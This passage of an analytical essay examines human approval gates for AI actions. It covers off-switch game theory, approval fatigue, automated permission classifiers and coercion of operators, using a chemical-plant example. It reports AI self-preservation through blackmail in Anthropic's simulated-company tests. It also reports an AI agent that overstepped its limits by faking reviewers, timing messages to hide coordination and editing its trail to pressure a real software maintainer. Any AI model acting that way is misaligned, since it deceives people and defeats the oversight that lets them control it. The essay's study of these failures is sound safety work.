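Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out how the AI's confidence affects its incentive. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

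Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the AI's own best guess. The AI has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human's decisions follow the value of the action more closely. An AI that is certain of U will wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Not waiting is sometimes reasonable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an AI that is certain and wrong will bypass a competent engineer for the same reason. Making the AI extremely uncertain would not solve this, because it would then be of little use.

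The game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, and its AI's incentive to ask comes from learned rewards rather than uncertainty about what the human wants.

### Whether an AI should disobey an operator who errs

If humans err, an AI that always does what they say will repeat their errors. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive an order at every step from a human who knows what is valuable. One robot follows each order. The other uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then does what is best according to that estimate. Milli and colleagues proved that, if its model of the human is correct, the best estimating robot never does worse on average than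 the obedient one, and that it follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the more the human erred, the more the estimating robot gained in the long run by disobeying, but the longer it took to learn what the human wanted.

Suppose the plant's engineer has refused every transfer into an uncleaned tank for a year and then approves one. The AI might reasonably infer that the approval was a slip, hold off and ask again. By the same reasoning, it might take an unexpected refusal for a slip and open the valve. Both responses count as disobedience in the model, but questioning an approval only adds a check and a short delay, whereas overriding a refusal means that the engineer's approval is no longer required. A plant can allow its AI to question approvals while forbidding it to override refusals.

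The theorem also depends on the AI having the right model of the human, and Milli and colleagues doubted that it would. They showed that the best robot's choices can change if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. A simpler robot avoids this problem by assuming the human has whatever preferences would make the orders so far most likely. But that robot disobeys too often if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and can then do worse than one that simply obeys. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

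The valve example supports this. If the AI thinks the engineer errs 45% of the time when the true rate is 0.5%, it acts without asking and gets 2 instead of 7.93. If it makes the opposite error, it waits and gets 1.7 instead of 2. Distrusting a good engineer therefore loses about twenty times as much as trusting a bad one. This comparison would change if refusing a good action were very harmful, as when a vessel urgently needs to release pressure.

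Milli and colleagues suggested a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model would have led it to do the same. If not, it keeps following orders. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a faulty AI could pass the trial. Suppose the plant's AI has a bug that makes it treat "open valve 12 for ten minutes" and "open valve 12 for an hour" as the same action. It would correctly predict that the engineer would choose this action, and after the trial it might leave the valve open for an hour every time.

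In Carey's main example, the error is in the AI's values, not in its model of human error. One time in ten, a programming error gives the AI the wrong reward function, and in half of those cases it does something that loses the human 50 units of reward. These actions reduce the human's average reward by 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so the human should expect a loss whatever they order. A shutdown command makes no difference if the faulty AI can choose whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can gain 0.9 on average, but should expect a loss again if the AI can avoid the situations in which the command works.

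Carey argues that people need a shutdown button precisely when something else in the system has gone wrong, so the button should not depend on the AI's beliefs being correct. Carey recommends a small, separate module whose code programmers can verify. For the same reason, whatever keeps valve 12 shut until the engineer presses the approval button should not depend on the AI's estimate of the engineer's reliability.

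### Which remedy catches which error

An approval gate can include extra safeguards against accidental presses, but no single one works against every kind.

| Remedy | Slip | Mode error | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the action | Works if the engineer notices what they pressed | Works if the screen clearly shows that the valves are live | Works only if new information arrives in time |
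| Undo | Works if the action is reversible and someone notices | Same as for a slip | Works only once someone discovers the false belief |
| Typed confirmation | Stops most stray clicks | Works if the engineer has to type the mode, such as "LIVE" | Little help |
| Second deliberate act by the same person | Works if the two acts are different enough | Little help unless the second act reveals the mode | Little help |
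| Approval by a second person | Usually works | Works if the second person knows the mode | Works if the second person does not share the false belief |

A delay is useful because people often catch their own slips, sometimes just as they begin to act. Norman points out that they need feedback to do this, because they have to compare what happened with what they expected. A message like "Valve 12 will open in 60 seconds" gives the engineer more to compare than "Approved" does. In Hawaii, the officers first learned that a live alert had gone out when a phone sounded a minute later. If the software had announced the alert to the room and then waited a minute before sending it, the colleagues who knew about the drill could have stopped the alert. In a real attack, though, the delay would have used up one of only 12 or 13 minutes of warning.

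Undoing an action is often hard. The Hawaii agency cancelled the alert after five minutes, which stopped further transmission but did not remove the warning from people's phones. A correction took 38 minutes, partly because the agency had no procedure for a false alert. According to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, the officer who sent the alert did not respond when told to send the cancellation. At the plant, shutting valve 12 would stop more acid from flowing but would not reverse a reaction that had already begun.

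Typing a confirmation takes more deliberate action than clicking, and the wording of the prompt matters. *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (NPSTC, 2018) reports that the FCC recommended prompts with specific language and separate environments for tests and live alerts. But answering a prompt can also be a slip. *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (UXmatters, 2020) gives the example of someone who edits a document for an hour, closes it, and clicks "Yes" without thinking when the computer asks whether to close it without saving.

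A second deliberate act helps most if it is unlike the first. If the engineer had to make two independent presses, each with a 0.5% slip rate, the chance of at least one false approval over 200 bad requests would fall from 63% to about 0.5%. But two clicks on the same spot soon become one habit, so a single slip produces both. The engineer is less likely to turn a key across the room out of habit. Neither a second click nor a key would have stopped the Hawaii officer, who would have used either willingly.

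In *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), the FCC's Nicole McGinnis testified that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one officer believed the threat was real. Hawaii's emergency management agency now requires two officers for every alert and test. This works when the second person can check the facts independently. If both of the plant's engineers rely on the same AI description, and it omits the cleaning agent in the holding tank, they will probably make the same mistake.

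## When the operator approves without reading

In an unread approval, the operator means to press "approve" but has not judged the action. For example, an engineer sees the fortieth request of the night, recognises the layout and approves it without thinking about the holding tank it concerns. This differs from a slip, because the engineer intended the press, and from a mistaken belief, because the engineer formed no belief about the tank. A second engineer adds little protection if neither engineer reads the request.

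Automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's suggestions, can leave the same record. An engineer with this bias might read the whole request, remember seeing a cleaning crew at the holding tank, and still approve the transfer because the AI describes the tank as empty. The engineer judged the action but gave the AI's description too much weight.

An engineer who approved the request without reading it would have approved it even if it had included the words "this will release toxic gas", whereas an engineer with automation bias would have refused it.

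In many real cases, the operator reads only part of the request. An engineer may check the valve number and the duration but skip the line about the tank's contents. That approval gives some protection against opening the wrong valve but none against mixing the wrong chemicals.

An engineer may also stop reading for what seems a good reason, such as the AI's last thousand requests all being safe. But if three in every thousand requests were bad, there would still be about a 5% chance of a thousand safe ones in a row. At forty requests a night, that rate would produce a bad request about once every eight nights. A good record justifies some trust, but it is weak evidence about the rare bad requests that the approval gate is mainly there to catch.

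### The Citigroup trade

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell shares worth $58 million and entered an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority when it fined the firm, gives the sequence:

1. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the order's value. One unit cost about $7,684.
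2. The trader checked the size of the order in a single field. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.
3. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the rest.
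4. The software cancelled $248 billion of the order because it broke limits that no trader could override.
5. A final confirmation box gave the value of what remained as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

An algorithm began selling the shares in small portions, and other automatic controls suspended most of the orders. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after about 14 minutes. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

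Several of the errors defined so far appear in this trade. Typing the number into the wrong field was probably a slip. Relying on the one field that seemed to confirm the right amount resembles automation bias. Overriding hundreds of warnings after seeing at most 18 was an unread approval. The final "OK" was very likely another, since anyone who took in a figure of $196 billion would surely have stopped.

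One badly designed request was enough to cause this, without a long series of requests to wear the trader down. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined the firm, notes that the pop-up mixed 65 alerts about unbreakable limits with more than 600 that the trader could override. The warning that should have given the order's total value instead reported that the value could not be found.

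The controls that worked best didn't depend on anyone reading anything. Limits that the trader couldn't override stopped more than half of the order before it left the trader's screen. The FCA concluded that a similar limit on the order's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Much of the recent evidence on unread approvals comes from software. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's alternative, auto mode, automatically allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

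Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing human approvers with an automated one. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated approver.

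The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated approver blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the approver blocked 800 commands that a human had approved, while humans blocked only 6 that the approver allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
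| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The approver missed 116 commands. If the human testers' errors had been independent of the approver's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, but they caught only 6. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Adding the testers' refusals to the approver's would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few requests that passed an automated check might read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

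Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The approver's rate did not change. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached fifty may have been less careful from the start. Randomizing the position of the dangerous command would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic does not report whether it did so.

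The result also calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they had less at stake than the plant's engineer, who works next to the acid. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours software that recognises dangerous text. Even so, the testers missed 86% of commands that were meant to be obvious, so real users could do much better and still miss many of them.

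### What users do with real requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. We can't tell from this rate alone whether they read the prompts, because an attentive user would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. This suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, perhaps because plans come up less often and are easier to relate to what they want. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to attention.

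Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An approval gate that prompts users too often may therefore protect nobody, because they turn it off.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had all been flagged for review by its safety systems and came only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones.

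These users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, the manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. The figures are consistent with the experiment, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

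### Automated approvers in current products

Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, as of version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code also have automated approvers.

Anthropic describes the original design of auto mode as letting the agent read files and edit those within the user's project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system refers the decision to the human.

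The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. A plant AI would therefore gain nothing by slanting its description of an action, though it could still gain by making the action itself look harmless.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

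*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the task were not. It examined 253 actions that changed something, and found that auto mode let through 81% of those the user had not authorised. This was partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never saw. Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The paper attributes the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to its deliberately ambiguous tasks, and does not treat the two figures as contradictory.

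Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. In one task, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposes to delete a colleague's. The researchers first recorded each approver's decisions, then had it judge the same actions again with and without a sentence stating what the user permitted. The last two columns show the results of the repeat test.

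| Product | Unauthorised actions approved in the original run | Approved on repeat, limits unstated | Approved on repeat, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

Switching to a more capable model did not reliably help. The approvers mostly lacked information, since 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the user's request or in the results of the agent's earlier steps. When the agents received the stated limits and repeated the tasks, none proposed an unauthorised action. But those limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions are unlikely to be.

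These results limit what the comparison with human testers can show. Suppose the plant's engineer tells the AI to empty the idle tanks on line 3, forgetting to mention that one of them holds material for another team's trial. The engineer would recognise the problem on reading a request to drain that tank, but an automated approver that knows only the instruction would not. Anthropic's experiment used commands whose danger was clear from the text and testers who had no private knowledge of the project, so it left out one of the main advantages a human has.

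An automated approver can also fail because it judges a command's wording without knowing what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a script it calls. At the plant, "run flush routine 3" could be just as misleading if somebody had changed the routine to open valve 12.

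Wu and colleagues tested several approvers on 682 tasks in which an agent could cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks with no approver and in 14.8% with auto mode. However, they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's own. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approver what changed. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of the tasks.

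They also built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but only one task in each pair concealed something harmful. Their approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it did not see the effects of the commands, and 1.0% when it did. When it saw the effects, it also blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Making an approver stricter is a poor substitute for showing it the consequences. The plant can't run a batch of acid and then roll it back, so it would need an accurate simulator to show the operator the effects before approval.

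Other tests favour auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack it with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". But he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and wants more independent confirmation that it resists hidden instructions.

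The evidence supports using an automated check in place of approvals given without reading, but it doesn't show that the check is better than careful reading. Anthropic earlier called the change "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

### When asking more often is less safe

If each request uses up some of the operator's attention, asking about more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests they have already handled. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

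r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request C, their capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by s with each request until it reaches a minimum, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 70% chance of catching a dangerous action at the fortieth request and a 20% chance from the sixty-fifth onwards.

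Suppose the plant's AI takes 100 actions in a night and ten of them are dangerous. Software ranks the actions by apparent risk, and the AI asks the engineer only about those at the top of the ranking. The top 20 include six of the dangerous actions, the top 40 include nine and the top 60 include all ten. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the engineer's queue, the expected results are:

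| Requests to the engineer | Dangerous actions never shown | Dangerous actions shown but approved | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Asking about everything is the worst of the four policies, even though the engineer sees every dangerous action. Going from 60 requests to 100 adds 40 harmless ones, whose only effect is to tire the engineer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

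This depends on the ranking being informative. If the software chose actions at random, an average of one in ten additional requests would be dangerous. Even a tired engineer would catch at least 20% of those, which would otherwise all go through unseen, so asking about everything would be best. A plant should reduce requests only if it can tell fairly reliably which ones are routine.

Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 actions by a coding agent, using risk scores from a language model. The safest policy sent 64% of the actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and let through 42% of the dangerous actions. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions. Both rates of missed dangerous actions are high partly because the set of actions was deliberately difficult.

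An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones to get it approved. In Turan's simulation, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time when the policy sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the policy sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. An AI rewarded for approvals could discover the same tactic without an outside attacker.

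No people took part in these simulations, and Turan says that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's experiment supports the curve's decline but not its starting point. Turan's reviewer is perfect when fresh, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Even if they had stayed that alert throughout, they would have missed about 83%. Fatigue made their performance worse, but most of the failure must have had other causes, such as habits formed before the study or a lack of interest in somebody else's code. Sending people fewer requests may therefore not be enough to make them read each one.

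### How overseeing can weaken the overseer

Fatigue of this kind might pass after a night's sleep, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI also does lasting damage to the abilities oversight requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in.

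An engineer who has worked the valves by hand knows how long a transfer takes and which gauge tends to stick. That knowledge fades over two years of approving an AI's transfers, and a newly hired engineer may never acquire it. Both may go on approving ordinary requests without trouble. Their lack of knowledge becomes apparent only when a request is unusual, which is when their judgement matters most.

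Mitchell and colleagues add that when developers train an AI on approvals, weak oversight can teach it what tired people approve. An alert engineer might approve 95% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, and training on these decisions would strongly favour sound plans. A tired engineer might approve 95% of sound plans and 90% of unsound ones, or 97% of unsound ones that come with a short, confident summary. Training would then slightly favour an unsound plan with a confident summary over a sound plan with a candid one. The next version's requests would be easier to approve without thinking, and the engineer would get even less practice at judging them.

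One of the three objections the paper answers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent's user must follow a plan with many steps and authorise the agent's actions. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as the agents change. Supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Pilots and plant operators have learned to supervise complicated machines, though usually with training and regular practice that most users of AI agents don't get.

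Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records help, but point out that an explanation is useful only to someone with the attention and knowledge to assess it, and that it can make people trust a wrong answer more. Caper's results suggest that good evidence can greatly improve a decision, but the approver in that experiment was a language model that processed every report it received. An engineer who has stopped reading would not benefit in the same way.

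The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with human wishes that nobody will need to watch them closely. Nobody has yet shown this, and a common alignment method trains AI on human preferences. If the people giving those preferences have become poor judges, the AI will learn their errors. This argument is weaker for training methods that don't rely on human ratings, but someone would still need to check that those methods had worked.

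The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of several kinds of automation, early findings about people who write essays with AI, and developers' reports of their own experience. They do not present a study that measured whether people's judgement declined over months of approving an agent's actions. The feedback loop is likewise a prediction about what training would do, and its strength depends on how much weight developers give approvals.

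If the argument is right, the fatigue model's advice to send the engineer only the riskiest requests has a drawback. It saves attention, but it also leaves the engineer with harder cases to judge and less contact with the plant's ordinary operation. Approving forty routine transfers a night would do little to maintain the engineer's skill, since they can do it without thinking about the plant. Working the valves by hand from time to time would preserve more of that skill without adding requests to the queue.

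## When the operator is threatened or pressured

An engineer who understands a request may still approve an action they know is wrong. Suppose the engineer has checked the holding tank, found the cleaning agent and decided to refuse the transfer. Then someone messages them, names their children's school and tells them to approve it. The engineer presses "approve". A clearer description of the tank would have made no difference, because the engineer had already judged the request correctly. Typed confirmations and delays would not help much either, since a frightened engineer will type the confirmation and wait out the delay.

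The threat may come from the AI, from an outsider or from the engineer's own employer. An outsider can coerce the engineer even if the AI behaves well and describes the transfer honestly. An employer rarely has to threaten the engineer openly, because the engineer depends on it for a salary.

### What makes pressure coercive

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, which controls how a person's body moves, from volitional coercion, which arranges their situation so that they have to act to avoid harm. Contract law in English-speaking countries draws a similar line. If someone seizes a person's hand and drags the pen across the page, there is no contract, but if the person signs because of an improper threat, there usually is a contract, which the victim can cancel. Cancelling a coerced approval would not help the plant once the acid has flowed.

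If someone forces an engineer's finger onto the button, the engineer hasn't decided anything, so the press isn't an approval, just as a signal from a faulty wire wouldn't be. An engineer who presses the button under threat does make a decision, and the log will correctly record who made it and when.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most influential modern analysis of coercion in 1969. He left out physical force and considered only threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Applied to the plant, an AI coerces the engineer into approving if and only if:

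1. The AI aims to keep the engineer from refusing.
2. It communicates a claim to the engineer.
3. According to the claim, the AI will respond to a refusal by bringing about something that makes refusing less attractive than approving.
4. The engineer finds the claim credible.
5. The engineer does not refuse.
6. Part of the engineer's reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

Under the fifth condition, a threat the engineer defies is only attempted coercion, though some philosophers disagree. A defied threat produces no false approval, but the plant should still take the AI out of service.

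A threat proposes to make a person who refuses worse off than they would otherwise have been, and an offer does not. This baseline can be difficult to choose. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some service. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so he counted it as a threat.

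Either a reward or a penalty can make an approval gate fail. A $500 bonus for approving and a $500 fine for refusing give the engineer the same financial reason to approve, whether or not the tank is clean.

Alan Wertheimer's theory, which draws on American law, sets two tests for coercion. The proposal must threaten to make the person worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and it must leave them no reasonable choice but to give in. The second test mainly determines whether the person is responsible for what they did. If someone threatens to break the engineer's window unless the engineer releases poison gas, the engineer can reasonably be expected to accept the broken window. Under Wertheimer's theory, an engineer who gives in has not been coerced and is to blame.

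That may be the right verdict on the engineer, but the gas has still been released. For an approval gate, it makes sense to count any threat that changes the engineer's answer as coercion, even a weak one. Giving in to a grave threat can also be right. If an intruder will otherwise blow up the whole plant, a small acid leak may be the lesser harm. The press is still a false approval, because the engineer would have refused without the threat.

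### Truthful warnings and indispensable machines

Suppose the AI reports that pressure is rising in the storage tank, and that the tank will explode at three o'clock unless the engineer approves opening valve 12. If this is true and the AI did not cause it, the AI has given a warning. Nozick's third condition is not met because the AI would not bring about the explosion. The engineer has very little choice, but Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only people can coerce, not circumstances. The approval can be valid, since the engineer may sincerely judge that opening the valve is best.

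The same words can be a threat if the AI is responsible for the danger. The AI may have let the pressure build up so that the engineer would have to agree. Or it may be able to open a relief valve without approval, as it does on other nights, but be refusing to do so until the engineer approves valve 12. Joel Feinberg's account of coercion covers both cases. It requires the coercer to have actively intervened in the victim's options, so that the victim cannot both refuse and escape the harm.

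If the AI has invented the rising pressure, it has deceived the engineer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests is different from coercion. The engineer can't tell from the AI's message which of these cases they are in. They need a pressure gauge that the AI does not control, a record of what the AI did over the previous hours, and a way to relieve the pressure without the AI.

A harder case is an AI that has become indispensable. Suppose that after five years nobody on the shift can run the valves by hand, and the AI will not continue the night's work unless the engineer approves its plan. The philosopher David Zimmerman tested whether such proposals are coercive by asking what would have happened if the proposer had not interfered. If an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, the offer is coercive if the employer has been stopping people from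 building boats. By this test, the AI coerces the engineer if it discouraged the plant from training staff or maintaining the manual controls. If the plant merely let those skills lapse, the AI may be exploiting its position without coercing anyone.

Joan McGregor rejects this emphasis on how the imbalance arose. On her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party has no alternative, the stronger party can influence whether something seriously bad happens to them, and it takes advantage of this. Her account fits the gate better because the engineer's refusal has equally bad consequences whether or not the AI planned the dependence. In both cases, the remedy is to make the plant able to run safely for a while without the AI.

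### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would make threats without being told to, by placing them in simulated companies as agents with access to email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that the company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that the model threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found harmful behaviour across them.

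The experiments varied what might provoke a model. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) explains that models chose harmful actions, such as blackmail and corporate espionage, to achieve their assigned goals or preserve their autonomy. The researchers looked in particular at goals that conflicted with a change in the company's direction. Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, which reported that in an earlier test with a similar story, the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer".

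These results show that models could recognise a secret as a means of pressure and use it without anyone suggesting blackmail, but not how often a model would do so at work. The researchers had supplied the secret, the motive and the victim's address in a handful of emails, whereas a real mailbox contains thousands of messages and rarely all three. The executive was fictional, so the experiments measured whether models made threats but not whether people gave in to them. The threats were also meant to prevent a shutdown. A model could use the same secret to get valve 12 opened, but the experiments did not test that.

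Another objection is that the models may have known the story was fiction, and a model that threatens a fictional character might not threaten a real person. This is reasonable, but events in 2026 made it harder to rely on.

### Fake reviewers and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an evaluation in July 2026 in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents targeted real people and organisations outside the simulation.

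In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Changes needed the approval of a maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after the code. The agent's testers had not built this approval gate. The agent researched the maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the change. One fake account claimed to have reviewed the code independently. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay that account's message by a few minutes so that the two accounts would not seem coordinated. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

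Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions at nine. Combined with AISI's totals, this gives:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions came from one long effort by one agent, so the table does not show how often models pressure people. The setup also encouraged the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents that had everything they needed still broke the rules.

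The agent relied on deceit and a false impression of agreement rather than threats, so it did not coerce the maintainer in Nozick's sense. The incident is still the clearest real example of an AI manipulating a human to get approval, and the agent chose this method itself.

It is also an example of a human check that worked. The maintainer could inspect the code as well as the agent's account of it, and could refuse without losing pay or falling behind on a delivery. A suspicious member of the public also opened the code in an isolated environment. The person who spotted the attack was a student, and iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle* reports that the student only later learned that the other side of the argument was an AI agent. Public software projects attract strangers who look for problems, but an operator in a plant's control room at four in the morning has no such help.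 Neely (2026) concludes in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* that approvers need information that does not come from the agent. UK AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The institute then investigated whether Mythos 5 had thought its victims were part of the test by recreating the evaluation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in other companies' models. A model's belief that it is being tested is therefore weak reassurance, because it may believe this even when it is not being tested.

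UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The evaluation did not cover blackmail, so it does not show whether newer models would threaten an executive more or less readily than the 2025 ones.

### Managers who penalise refusals

An employer may legitimately tell an engineer to do the job or be fired. Philosophers who think a proposal must be illegitimate to be coercive would not call this coercion. Others would, just as they think a police officer coerces an armed suspect by saying "drop the gun or I will shoot". Whichever side is right, if a manager cuts the bonus of any operator who refuses too many requests, an approval becomes weaker evidence that the operator thinks the action is safe.

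Suppose an accident would harm the engineer by the equivalent of 1,000 units, through injury, guilt and damage to their career, and each refusal reduces their bonus by 20 units. An engineer who considers only these losses will approve any transfer with less than a 2% chance of an accident. If they would refuse anything above 0.1% without the penalty, every approval between 0.1% and 2% is a false one. Better information can lead to a false approval. An engineer who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5% will treat it as 3% and refuse. If a new sensor shows that it is 1%, they will approve.

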